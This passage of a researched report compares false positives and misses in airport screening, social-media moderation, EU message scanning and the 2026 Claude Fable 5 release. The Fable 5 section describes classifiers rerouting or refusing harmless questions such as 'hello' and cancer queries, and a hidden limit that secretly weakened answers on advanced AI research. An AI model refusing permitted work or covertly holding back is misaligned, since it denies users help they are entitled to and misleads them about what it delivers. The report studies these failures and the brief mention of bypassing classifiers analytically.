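The TSA responded with a revised list of 36 behaviors and 178 sources to support them. The Fiscal Times' *TSA Agents Ferreting Out Terrorists May Be Flying Blind* reports that GAO found only three of the sources were valid evidence, and that these supported eight of the behaviors, leaving 28 with no valid evidence.

An officer who does no better than chance has a d′ of 0, like the imaginary filter. If such an officer stops 1% of innocent passengers, they will also stop about 1% of terrorists. The studies leave some room for doubt because spotting a lie in a psychology study differs from spotting a bomber. GAO wrote that the available evidence did not support the method. Roth went further and told the Senate he had deep concerns that the program was "both expensive and ineffective."

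Roth also described two cases in which officials stopped terrorists partly because of the terrorists' behavior. In 1999 a customs officer found explosives in the car of a man who was acting strangely and planned to bomb Los Angeles airport. In 2001 an immigration officer turned away a man who was meant to be the twentieth hijacker on September 11. Like false alarms, these successes are vivid but poor evidence of how well a program works, because nobody knows how many dangerous people the same kind of judgment let through.

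### What travelers think of screening

In a Gallup telephone poll of 1,014 American adults in July 2012, a small majority rated the TSA's performance positively, and recent flyers were slightly more positive than everyone else. If searches and false alarms made people lose faith in screening, flyers should have been less positive. Opinions on effectiveness were mixed, but most people, including most air travelers, said that the screening was at least somewhat effective at preventing terrorism.

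The Gallup poll counts against the idea that going through airport screening generally destroys belief that it works. The poll can't show that going through screening strengthens that belief, because people who hate the checkpoint may avoid flying, and flyers probably differ from other people in income and age. Most of the flyers polled had also probably passed through screening without a false alarm.

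People may take inconvenience as a sign of rigor. A guard who searches every bag seems harder to fool than one who waves everyone through, just as the managers of the nuclear plant in White and Eiser's study seemed more trustworthy after a false alarm. If many travelers think this way, visible inconvenience could support belief in a safeguard, and removing it could make people feel less safe.

Airport polls offer only weak evidence about how inconvenience affects travelers' belief that screening works. In a 2015 poll reported by Security Magazine, 31.5% of respondents said they would most like to eliminate the removal of shoes, and 19.2% chose the limits on liquids. But 23.1% would not have eliminated anything. Some of them may have seen the inconvenience as a sign of protection, while others may not have minded it. Those who wanted to keep their shoes on may have thought the rule worked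 but still found it annoying.

Individual travelers can judge a scanner's false alarms separately from its ability to find bombs. Lynne Goldstein, an archaeologist with two artificial knees, told ProPublica that a cotton shirt had set off the scanner several times, and that officers had given her a full pat-down the last time. She still preferred the scanner because her knees always set off the metal detector, and said, "I actually like the machine." Jason Ritchie, a chemist searched because of the pockets on his cargo pants, called the experience frustrating. Neither is quoted as saying that the scanner could not find a bomb.

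The German government came close to collecting better evidence. During the Hamburg trial, an institute surveyed 452 passengers after they had gone through the scanner. Comparing belief in the scanner between those who had needed a further search and those who had not would have shown whether a false alarm went with more or less confidence. The government told parliament that the survey was scientifically sound, but its answers did not include the results or say whether the institute had asked about effectiveness. The American polls did not compare such groups or vary how much trouble travelers went through, so they can't show how large either effect is, or which is larger.

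### What the critics object to

Critics who call airport security theater are mostly not complaining about false alarms. Schneier, who popularized the phrase, says in the Newsweek article that "so much of it doesn't make us any safer." Schneier's examples of theater are rules: taking off shoes, scanning laptops separately, checking photo ID, confiscating tiny blades and limiting liquids. Schneier says the two most important improvements since September 11 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they must fight back.

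A rule of this kind treats everyone alike and classifies nobody, so it is not a false positive. Whether the shoe rule was useless doesn't depend on whether scanners mistake sweat for a bomb. Schneier has also criticized the TSA for misses, and his 2015 blog post about the covert tests begins "This isn't good." Both arguments are about whether screening stops attacks, and they require evidence that a passenger in the line doesn't have, such as test results or a comparison with other defenses.

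Price disagrees with Schneier about the facts, arguing that passengers might not realize a hijacking was under way and that future attackers could bring guns or explosives. The article also points out that a locked cockpit door doesn't stop a bomb. Price says screening procedures are not theater, though he sees some benefit in "a little bit of theater" with a strong system behind it. He also wants today's checkpoints to be judged by newer tests rather than old audits.

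The TSA defended itself by describing things its officers had caught, including a knife in a tube of toothpaste and a smoke grenade in a jar of peanut butter. Publicizing these finds gives people something to remember besides being searched themselves. But people can't work out the catch rate from the catches alone. So many people fly that an agency that found one knife in twenty could still fill a list like this every week.

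In her Newsweek article, Rahmanan argues that if the TSA can't tell Americans which inconveniences make them safer, it "has little business insisting on them." This is a fair demand to make of an expensive program, but it concerns whether the inconvenience is justified rather than whether the screening works. A measure can work without anyone having shown that it does, especially when the government keeps the test results secret.

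### The end of the shoe rule

The TSA began requiring passengers to take off their shoes in August 2006, nearly five years after Richard Reid tried to blow up a flight to Miami with explosives in his shoes. Reason, a libertarian magazine, called the rule "widely resented and ridiculed" and noted that almost no other country enforced one. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, ended it on July 8, 2025. She said a pilot program had shown that the TSA's equipment could keep flights safe without it (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

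Dropping such a familiar measure might have lowered travelers' confidence if they had seen the measure as a sign of rigor, or raised it if they had seen the measure as theater. Prevue Meetings' *Travelers Seek Easier Security, More ATC Support* describes a poll by the U.S. Travel Association and Ipsos in which most Americans approved of the change. In addition, 73% favored leaving laptops in bags, and 86% favored allowing larger quantities of liquid. Most travelers still considered screening too much of a hassle.

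The share of air travelers who rated their latest trip excellent or good rose from 71% in 2024 to 75% in 2025. That rating covers the whole trip, including fares and delays, so it is a poor measure of their views on security. None of these figures measures whether people thought screening was more or less likely to stop a bomb once they could keep their shoes on. The approval suggests that few people valued the rule enough to want it back, which is some evidence that travelers didn't see taking off their shoes as a strong sign of rigorous screening.

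Covert tests later suggested that the shoes-off rule had done some good. According to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*, a classified inspector general audit concluded that ending the rule had created a new weakness in screening. In April 2026, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA bring the rule back. She was concerned about threats that might get through, and she based her complaint on tests that travelers could not see.

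The audit does not settle the argument with Schneier, who still listed shoe removal among the useless measures in November 2026. The rule was in force during the 2015 and 2017 tests, and testers still got past the checkpoints most of the time. It may have closed one gap while leaving others open, and how much safety it added depends on whether attackers would have used the others.

Travelers had little chance to take the audit into account. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Noem testified that the department had carried out all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote that his office had received no evidence that it had. When travelers gave their ratings in 2025, they knew that the line was moving faster and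 that officials had called the change safe.

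## Content moderation: wrongful removals and the response of users, platforms and lawmakers

Social media users can see some of what a moderation system misses, whereas airport travelers never learn which weapons got past the scanner. The same user may have a harmless post removed and also see a threat that was left up. Researchers call the first error over-moderation and the second under-moderation. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a paper on commercial tools for detecting hate speech, argues that under-moderation makes people feel less safe and trust the platform less. Users who conclude that moderation doesn't work may have better evidence than the removal of their own post, since they may also have seen harmful posts left up.

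### What people say when they lose a post

For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Reddit has more than a million communities, each with its own volunteer moderators. A program collected recent posts at random, checked three hours later which ones moderators had removed, and sent each removed post's author a private message with a link to the post. About 8% of the people contacted answered, leaving 907 usable responses. Sixty percent disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed.

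The researchers also asked people to explain in their own words how they felt about the removal, and sorted 849 answers into ten themes. The table lists the six themes that were complaints and the judgment each most closely matches. An answer could fit several themes.

| Complaint | Share of answers | Closest judgment |
|---|---|---|
| No idea why the post was removed | 36.9% | annoying or unfair |
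| Frustration at losing the post | 28.7% | annoying |
| Moderation is unjust | 28.5% | unfair |
| Poor communication, or none | 15.7% | annoying |
| Rules are hard to follow | 11.9% | annoying |
| Trouble with automated tools | 3.9% | inaccurate |

None of the ten themes was about moderation failing to stop harmful posts. That is weak evidence that people didn't believe it was failing, because nobody asked them about it. The smallest theme covered 2.5% of the answers, so a rarer remark might not have become a theme. Many of the removals also had nothing to do with danger. One man had a question removed because he posted it outside the thread reserved for questions, which gave him little reason to think Reddit was failing to protect anyone.

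Jhaver and colleagues did not check which removals were mistakes. In 18% of the answers, users accepted the removal as appropriate. Some of these users were self-described trolls who had expected the removal and only wanted people to see their posts first. One hoped for "confused and funny reactions" to a post he called disgusting. Another user, who posted to win converts, was content "even if only one person repents." These users were better placed to say how well moderation works than those who felt wronged, because they had seen their own posts reach readers before a moderator acted.

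*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) examines who loses posts and accounts. In a first survey of 909 Americans, 29% said a platform had removed their content in the past year for reasons they disagreed with, and 12% had lost an account. Among transgender respondents, 46% had lost content, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents. Conservatives also lost content more often than moderates, and Black respondents lost accounts more often than white respondents. The researchers deliberately recruited many people from minority groups, so the overall percentages do not represent the whole country.

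A second survey asked people about their experiences in detail, and the researchers analyzed the answers of 207 who were conservative, transgender or Black. They compared the posts people described with the platforms' rules. Much of what conservatives had lost, such as false claims about COVID-19, broke those rules. Transgender people had more often lost posts that the rules allowed, including educational material about surgery. One participant reported that a platform had flagged videos of cats napping and playing with feathers as inappropriate sexual content. The researchers relied only on participants' descriptions of the posts.

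Twenty of the 207 people said the platform had left up similar content from others, which was the most common perception. Ten saw a bias against conservatives, ten described censorship, and six saw a bias against transgender people. Again, no category covered a failure to stop harm, though the researchers listed only categories that applied to at least three people.

Users who complain that similar content stayed up are usually objecting to unfair treatment rather than to missed violations. Someone who thinks their own post was harmless presumably thinks the same of the similar posts, so in their eyes the platform's only mistake was removing theirs. The similar posts would be misses only if they were harmful, and then the platform would have been right to remove the user's post too.

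Users who get no explanation for a removal tend to come up with their own. *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (West, 2018) surveyed 519 users who had experienced moderation, explored their "folk theories" of how the systems work, and argues that moderation should educate users instead of punishing them. On Reddit, moderators can remove a post without telling its author, and 42% of Jhaver and colleagues' respondents learned of the removal only from the survey invitation. Some whose political posts had disappeared without notice decided that the moderators were biased against their views. Someone can believe that moderators silence certain views and still believe that they stop threats or scams.

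Many people who only see an intervention they consider mistaken also suspect bias. *Misinformation interventions are common, divisive, and poorly understood* (Saltz, Barari and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2021 survey of 1,207 Americans about how platforms handle false information, such as with warning labels. Among those who had seen labels they considered wrong, 59% of strong Republicans and 43% of strong Democrats blamed biased judgment. In nearly every political group, more people blamed bias than honest mistakes by people or software.

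The chemistry teacher in the earlier example could treat a mistaken block as a clue to the filter's threshold or quality, but someone who thinks the block was deliberate would draw conclusions mainly about the platform's motives. A biased system could still catch most of the dangerous posts from the side it dislikes, or even from both sides.

In the same survey, people who had seen inappropriate interventions supported interventions less, but people who had received an intervention themselves did not. This difference does not show that bystanders mind mistakes more than victims do, because a person whose post got a label may have thought the label was correct. Saltz and colleagues also warn that people who already disliked interventions may have been readier to call them inappropriate. They measured support, which they distinguish from effectiveness, so their results do not show that mistakes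 made anyone think labels were useless.

### Which error the public minds more

Surveys of the general public have mostly asked how much harmful speech people would leave up, which is only half of the trade-off. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked 2,564 Americans to judge 16 hypothetical cases each, in which someone had posted false or misleading claims on one of four subjects. Participants decided whether to remove the posts and what to do about the account.

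| Subject of the posts | Chose to remove the posts | Chose to suspend the account |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of climate change | 58% | 35% |
| Opposition to vaccines | 66% | 44% |
| Denial of the 2020 election result | 69% | 49% |
| Denial of the Holocaust | 71% | 51% |

Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to remove a post and 19 points more likely to suspend the account when the post had severe consequences, such as deaths, than when it had none. A repeat offense raised those chances by 4 and 17 points. It made little difference who posted, how many followers they had, or whether the claims were completely false or only misleading. Republicans were about evenly split on removing posts about three of the subjects and preferred to leave climate change denial up, while only a small minority of Democrats would have left any of the posts up.

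Every post in this experiment contained misinformation, so removing one was never a mistake in the ordinary sense. The results show that most Americans would accept a limit on free speech to prevent harm, but the experiment did not test how many accurate posts they would let platforms remove in order to catch one dangerous falsehood.

More recent experiments have the same limit. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed 2,622 Germans and Americans 20,976 invented posts modeled on real hateful speech, and found that the type and severity of the message mattered most. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, surveyed 13,475 people in ten countries about a post that called its targets "filthy animals" who should be punished. Most wanted the platform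 to act, regardless of whether the post attacked someone for their ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Americans supported intervention less than people in other countries, particularly France, Brazil and South Africa.

Theocharis and colleagues chose an extreme example so that people everywhere would be reacting to a clear violation. A moderation system makes most of its mistakes on unclear cases, such as a joke between friends or a victim quoting an insult. People who want a platform to remove the clearest violations may still object to the threshold needed to catch nearly all of them.

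A question about values is the closest these surveys come to comparing the two errors. Tech Policy Press' *What People Want From Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling* describes a ten-country survey in which people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly preferring free speech) to 100 (strongly preferring protection from harm). The average was highest in South Africa, at 56.3, and lowest in Sweden, at 37.4. Theocharis and colleagues found that in all ten countries, people who put protection first were much more likely to want posts removed and accounts suspended.

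Answers also depend on how the question describes the speech. In Knight Foundation's *Free Expression, Harmful Speech and Censorship in a Digital World* (2020), 65% of Americans preferred letting people express their views on social media, even offensive ones, to restricting speech by the standards of society. A year later, majorities in Kozyreva and colleagues' sample chose to remove posts on all four subjects. The findings are compatible because a view can be offensive without being false or leading to anyone's death, but a platform could cite either survey to claim public support.

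Researchers could directly test how people weigh missed threats against wrongful removals by asking them to choose between a system that removes 90 of every 100 threats along with 50 harmless posts and one that removes 70 threats and 10 harmless posts. They could then vary the numbers and the kind of threat. People might accept many more wrongful removals from a filter against child abuse than from one against insults, which would be reasonable because missing child abuse does more harm. This would show which error people consider worse, but not whether they take one as a sign of the other.

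### Meta chooses to catch less

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made this choice publicly in January 2025. In a statement titled *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, less than 1% of what people posted. He estimated that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes.

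By that estimate, the precision of Meta's moderation was between 80% and 90%. This is far higher than the imaginary weapons filter's one in a thousand, mainly because insults and scams are much more common. But if Meta removed three million items in a day, between 300,000 and 600,000 of them should have stayed up.

Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and replaced it with user-written notes. It also stopped using automated systems to search for less serious violations and, as Theocharis and colleagues describe, began relying more on users to report them. It kept automated searches for terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Meta also said it would require more confidence that a post broke the rules before removing it.

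Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described reducing wrongful removals as a trade-off, saying, "we're going to catch less bad stuff." This implies that he thought the filters worked at least in part, since switching off a filter that catches nothing would not increase misses. His stated reasons were accuracy and free expression. Some critics suspected that he also wanted to please the incoming Trump administration, which would explain the timing but would not affect whether the trade-off was real.

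Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It also estimated prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Prevalence barely changed in most other categories.

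So misses seem to have risen a little while mistakes fell a lot, though the two figures are hard to compare. Prevalence rises when people post more violent videos, even if the filters catch the same share of them. It can also fall when a company permits more, as Meta did in January 2025 when it relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. An insult that the new rules allow no longer counts as a miss in Meta's figures, but the person it targets may feel no better protected.

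Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. It did not publish a corresponding figure for the share of violating content it removed.

Outsiders can partly check a platform's estimates of its mistakes against appeals, because a platform that reverses a removal admits to a mistake. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains why these reversals give only a lower bound on the number of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 users appeal, and 40 get their posts back. At least 40 removals, or 4% of the total, were wrong. The true share could be higher, because many users don't bother to appeal and some, like those on Reddit, don't know that their post is gone. But it isn't necessarily 40%, because people probably appeal more often when they have a good case.

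The paper therefore advises platforms to publish the share of removals that could be appealed, and to report any projected total separately from the observed count. The bound can fail if reviewers restore posts that did break the rules. A platform could measure how often this happens by having other reviewers judge a sample of the successful appeals again without knowing the outcome. These figures give no information about harmful posts the platform misses, because people don't appeal when their posts stay up.

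### Accounts banned by mistake

A few months after Meta's announcement, Facebook and Instagram users began to complain of a wave of wrongful bans. In July 2025, BBC News reported on three people whose Instagram accounts Meta had closed for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. They described lost sleep, lost income and the fear of living with such an accusation. Meta restored their accounts after the BBC asked about them. More than 100 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them, and more than 27,000 signed a petition that blamed the company's automated moderation. Meta acknowledged a fault affecting Facebook groups but denied a wider problem.

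These numbers can't be used to measure how common the mistakes were. People write to the BBC when they have a grievance, and some who signed the petition may have broken the rules or never lost an account. The bans also didn't mean that Meta had broken its promise to make fewer mistakes, because that promise covered less serious violations. Meta had kept its automated searches for child exploitation, among other subjects.

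The people in the BBC's report complained that Meta had falsely accused them and that they couldn't reach a human who would look at the evidence. Both complaints are about accuracy and fairness. Their experience was much worse than losing a post, and they may understandably have also stopped believing that the system caught real abusers. Even a system that caught nearly all of them would need a better way to correct its mistakes, because a false accusation of child abuse can do lasting damage.

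### Scanning private messages in Europe

The same kind of error became a legislative issue in the European Union. Since 2021 a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules had let companies voluntarily scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law, which opponents called "chat control," that would let authorities order companies to scan.

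Much of the argument concerned reports that were useless to the police. American companies send suspicious material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse, which forwards reports to the country concerned. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office publishes how many of these reports describe a possible crime under German law.

| Year | Reports from NCMEC | Relevant under criminal law | Share not relevant |
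|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 136,437 | 89,844 | 34% |
| 2023 | 180,300 | 89,350 | 50% |
| 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 | 48% |

Opponents of scanning cite the last column as proof that about half of the reports are false alarms. A false alarm is serious for the people reported, because a company has read their private messages and passed them to the police without good reason. But an irrelevant report is not always a scanner error. Some material is illegal in the United States but legal in Germany, and some reports begin with a user's complaint.

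The error rate in Irish figures depends heavily on what counts as an error. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns against the proposal, the Irish police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020. They confirmed 852 of them, about 20%, as child abuse material, but classed only 471, about 11%, as false positives. Most reports were in neither group. From the same records, a critic could say that four out of five reports were not confirmed, and a supporter could say that only one in nine was wrong.

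The share of irrelevant reports would not show how many offenders the scanners miss, even if every irrelevant report were a scanner's mistake, because it is calculated only from messages that companies reported. Suppose that people in Germany sent 120,000 illegal messages in 2024 and that each relevant report concerned a different one. The scanners would have caught about 89% of them. If people had sent a million, the scanners would have caught about 11%. In both cases, 48% of the reports would have been irrelevant.

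Between 2022 and 2023, the number of reports the police received rose by almost 44,000, while the number of relevant ones fell by about 500. The share of irrelevant reports rose from a third to a half, but this again did not mean that scanning had stopped finding offenders, because it led the police to nearly as many possible crimes as before. The extra reports may still have done harm, because officers who have to sort through 90,000 irrelevant files have less time for the relevant ones. False positives can therefore cause officers to miss crimes, much as needless scanner alarms might make airport officers search less carefully.

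Child protection groups answered critics by pointing to what happened when scanning stopped. In December 2020, before the temporary exemption existed, a change in EU law made scanning legally doubtful, and Facebook stopped doing it in Europe. NCMEC said reports concerning the EU fell by 58% over the next 18 weeks. This is good evidence that scanning produced most of the reports, but weaker evidence of how many children it protected, since the figure includes irrelevant reports and doesn't count arrests or rescues.

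In its December 2023 review of the temporary exemption, the Commission found that the data from companies and national governments were too incomplete and inconsistent to show definitively whether the scanning was proportionate. It still supported continuing the scanning, on the grounds that voluntary reports had helped the police identify victims. The missing data included much of what was needed to judge effectiveness, such as how many convictions began with a scan.

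Most political opposition was based on rights. The European Parliament's position of November 2023 would have limited scanning to people or groups already under suspicion, required a judge's approval, and excluded encrypted messages. In October 2025, when Germany refused to support mandatory scanning, its justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, said that searching private chats without suspicion must be taboo in a state under the rule of law, an objection that would apply even if the scanners never made a mistake.

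Some opponents did argue that scanning would fail to protect children. In an open letter in September 2025, hundreds of scientists warned that detection tools would produce unacceptably many false positives and misses, and that offenders could easily evade them. They were right to separate these claims, because the police figures bear on error rates, while the claim about evasion rests on tests of the technology and on what a determined offender can do. If the scientists are right about evasion, scanning would mostly catch careless offenders, which might still help the children they abuse.

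In November 2025 the governments of the EU member states agreed on a version of the law without mandatory scanning. It would have made permanent the temporary exemption that let companies scan voluntarily, and left the details to negotiations with Parliament. The EU had already extended the exemption once, and it was set to end on April 3, 2026. By keeping scanning voluntary, the governments responded to the objection about rights without accepting that scanning was useless.

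## The release of Claude Fable 5 in 2026: a case with false positives and misses

Europe's argument over scanning private messages has gone on for years. A similar argument over the AI model Claude Fable 5 took three weeks in June 2026 and involved both false positives and misses. Users complained that the model's safety classifiers blocked harmless questions, and the US government restricted the model because researchers had found a way past the classifiers. Users, journalists and officials were all reacting to the same safeguards, so their objections can be compared.

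| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 16 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, and complaints about its filter follow |
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with broad, visible filters and one hidden limit |
| June 10 | News sites report blocks on "hello" and "cancer"; Anthropic agrees to make the hidden limit visible |
| June 12 | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends the model |
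| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier that flags more harmless coding requests |
| August 7 | An update cuts biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests |

### Complaints about Opus 4.7

Users were complaining about Anthropic's filters before the company released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, it conceded that the model was weaker than Mythos, a system it was holding back over safety concerns. Opus 4.7 had an updated classifier to enforce Anthropic's usage policy. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports that month of the classifier flagging seemingly harmless work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users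 said it had rejected prompts in Russian and teaching material for a cybersecurity lab, and had failed to recognize people Anthropic had already approved for security work.

Thirty is a small number for a widely used tool, though most people who run into a mistaken block probably don't report it. A thread on the forum for the code editor Cursor, titled *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy*, is about a user who got that message in reply to every request. Someone building a web calculator wrote that it was "clearly a bug." Another commenter called it "what safetyism looks like" and expected the restrictions to tighten as models improved.

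The first commenter doubted the filter's quality, and the second thought Anthropic had deliberately set it too strictly. The bug seems the better explanation, since even a very cautious filter shouldn't stop a calculator. Neither comment addressed whether dangerous requests were getting through.

### "Hello," "cancer" and "What is protein?"

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of trusted organizations, with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5's visible filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competitor. Flagged requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. At launch, Anthropic warned that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests but said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. For the time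 being, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, harmless or not, so that it could release Fable 5 sooner.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described this rerouting neutrally on the day of the launch. By the next day, users were posting examples of mistaken rerouting. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) described a session in which disease modeler Mike Famulare typed only "hello!" and was rerouted to Opus 4.8. Immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

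Reporters then tested the model themselves. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that simple questions about cancer, including how cancer misinformation spreads online, triggered the same switch. The Understanding AI newsletter article *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" also triggered it, although the question got a normal answer by the time the article came out. Silicon Canals lists questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and prions that triggered it too.

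These examples probably have different causes, though they seem equally silly. Anthropic had announced that it would block most biology, so the filter was working as announced when it blocked a question about protein, but a greeting has nothing to do with biology. Famulare wrote that the fallback occurred at the start of essentially every session on his account, before the tool had read any of his files. If the word itself had triggered the classifier, it would presumably have blocked greetings from everyone. The cause was more likely something in his account or in the software around the model.

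Security specialists had a related complaint. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Matt Suiche said that Fable 5 treated a request to write secure code as cybersecurity work, when it is just good engineering. He suspected the filter was "keyword based." In the same article, Valentina Palmiotti said the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post."

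If Suiche was right about keywords, the false positives would be a good reason to worry about misses, because a filter that only looks for certain words is easy to evade. But tests with health questions suggest that at least Fable 5's biology filter did more than match keywords.

### How often the filters stopped harmless questions

Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, entered 500 everyday health questions from a public collection into Fable 5 during the four days after its launch. The system sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8 before answering and cut off another 21 partway through an answer, so fewer than half got a complete answer from Fable 5. The 48.6% rate is far above Anthropic's figure of 5%, but that figure covers sessions of every kind, and most sessions are not about health.

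Questions about cancer were the most likely to fall back. Of the 30 questions containing the word "cancer," 27 fell back, but "Does a lump mean cancer?" got a full answer, so the word alone did not trigger the classifier. It stopped many questions about whether people survive a disease, but almost none about diagnosis or treatment.

Some decisions are harder to attribute to caution. "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" fell back to Opus 4.8, while the same question about high blood pressure went through. A cautious threshold should stop both or neither, so the pair suggests that the classifier was poor at telling such questions apart. But the researchers entered each question only once, so the result might differ on a second try. They also did not independently check that every question was harmless or record whether Opus 4.8 answered. Many users whose questions fell back may have received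 a good reply.

People who reached the model through their own software could fare worse. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that a flagged request sent this way was refused outright unless the developer had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave the model eight sets of medical test questions and got refusal rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. It refused 17.4% of questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam, mostly ones about basic science, and 1,115 of 1,122 questions on a test of rare diseases. The researchers found no sign that any refused question had gone to Opus 4.8.

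When Fable 5 answered the licensing questions, it was right 96.6% of the time. Its low overall score came mostly from questions that the other three models all answered correctly. A doctor comparing models could see exactly how much the filter lowered the score, but this kind of test doesn't measure any harm the filter prevented.

Whether Fable 5 was allowed to answer also varied in programming tasks. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents, which carry out programming tasks on their own, in locked-down computing environments. In the Fable 5 trials, Fable 5 did all the work in 72.4%, Opus 4.8 did all of it in 12.9%, and the two shared it in the remaining 14.7%. These environments largely concern security, so ordinary programmers would probably have seen fewer switches between the models.

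Comparisons with other companies' filters are limited. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none of the written questions in Okonkwo and colleagues' tests, but it was an older model that OpenAI may have had less reason to restrict. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 (19%) of Adiniaev and colleagues' 500 health questions, but only 25 of those were among the 243 that Fable 5 had rerouted. Gemini may have declined questions for other reasons, such as to avoid giving medical advice.

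### The hidden limit

The safeguard that caused the angriest reaction affected far fewer requests. On page 13 of Fable 5's system card, a 319-page report on safety tests and other disclosures, Anthropic wrote that the model would give weaker help with building the most advanced AI systems, without notifying users or switching them to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

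*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune report, describes a backlash that began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available AI models, called the policy "appalling." Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs." By the evening of June 10, Anthropic had apologized and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like the others.

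In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. A visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time, because people who see a block can keep trying requests until one gets through. People can't see when they have triggered a hidden safeguard, so Anthropic said it could aim the limit more narrowly and release the model quickly, with very few false positives. It now called this "the wrong tradeoff."

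The explanation makes sense as engineering, but secrecy has drawbacks that a count of false positives leaves out. Nobody who got a weakened answer by mistake would have known to complain, so outsiders could not have checked whether such mistakes really were very rare. And while a visible block affects only the person who gets it, once people know that a model may secretly hold back, anyone working on AI has reason to wonder whether each disappointing answer was deliberately weakened, even if the limit never affects them.

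Lambert's comments are the clearest evidence that hiding the limit did more damage than the visible filters, because he judged both. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that the visible filters could be frustrating but Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using them. He accused the company of misleading its users with the hidden limit. He later praised the quick reversal but added that it "does not fully address the trust that has been broken." Anthropic also gave up the hidden limit within two days but kept the broad biology filter until August.

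Besides its secrecy, people disliked that the limit restricted researchers who might compete with Anthropic, while the company went on using its best model for its own research. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained about this imbalance of power, which a visible notice does not correct. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. It is impossible to tell how much of the anger would have arisen if the limit had been visible from the start.

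The reaction fits White and Eiser's finding that openness affects how much people trust those who manage a danger. But Lambert had lost trust in Anthropic's honesty and in the answers he would get, and neither is a belief about how many attackers the cybersecurity filter stops.

### What users and commentators complained about

Most of the complaints fit one of three judgments, but some users also suspected a motive. In a Reddit post included in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*, someone who did software security research wrote that every question got flagged and wondered whether Anthropic was trying to push researchers into paying for access.

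| Judgment | Example | Speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Annoying | "unusable at this point" | a Reddit user, in OffSeq |
| Inaccurate | "The word 'cancer' is flagged as a biosecurity risk" | Derya Unutmaz, in Claburn |
| Inaccurate | "a little too trigger-happy for launch" | Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, in Goldman |
| Unfair | "They've said they'll sabotage others who try" | Jeremy Howard, in Goldman |

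None of these people said that the filters failed to stop anyone dangerous. "Trigger-happy" suggests that the filter stopped too much. Ball's remark about hype came closer, but it was about why companies talk about safety, not whether a filter works. His remark resembles Yitz's 2022 prediction that heavy-handed filters would lead the public to dismiss AI safety as a whole.

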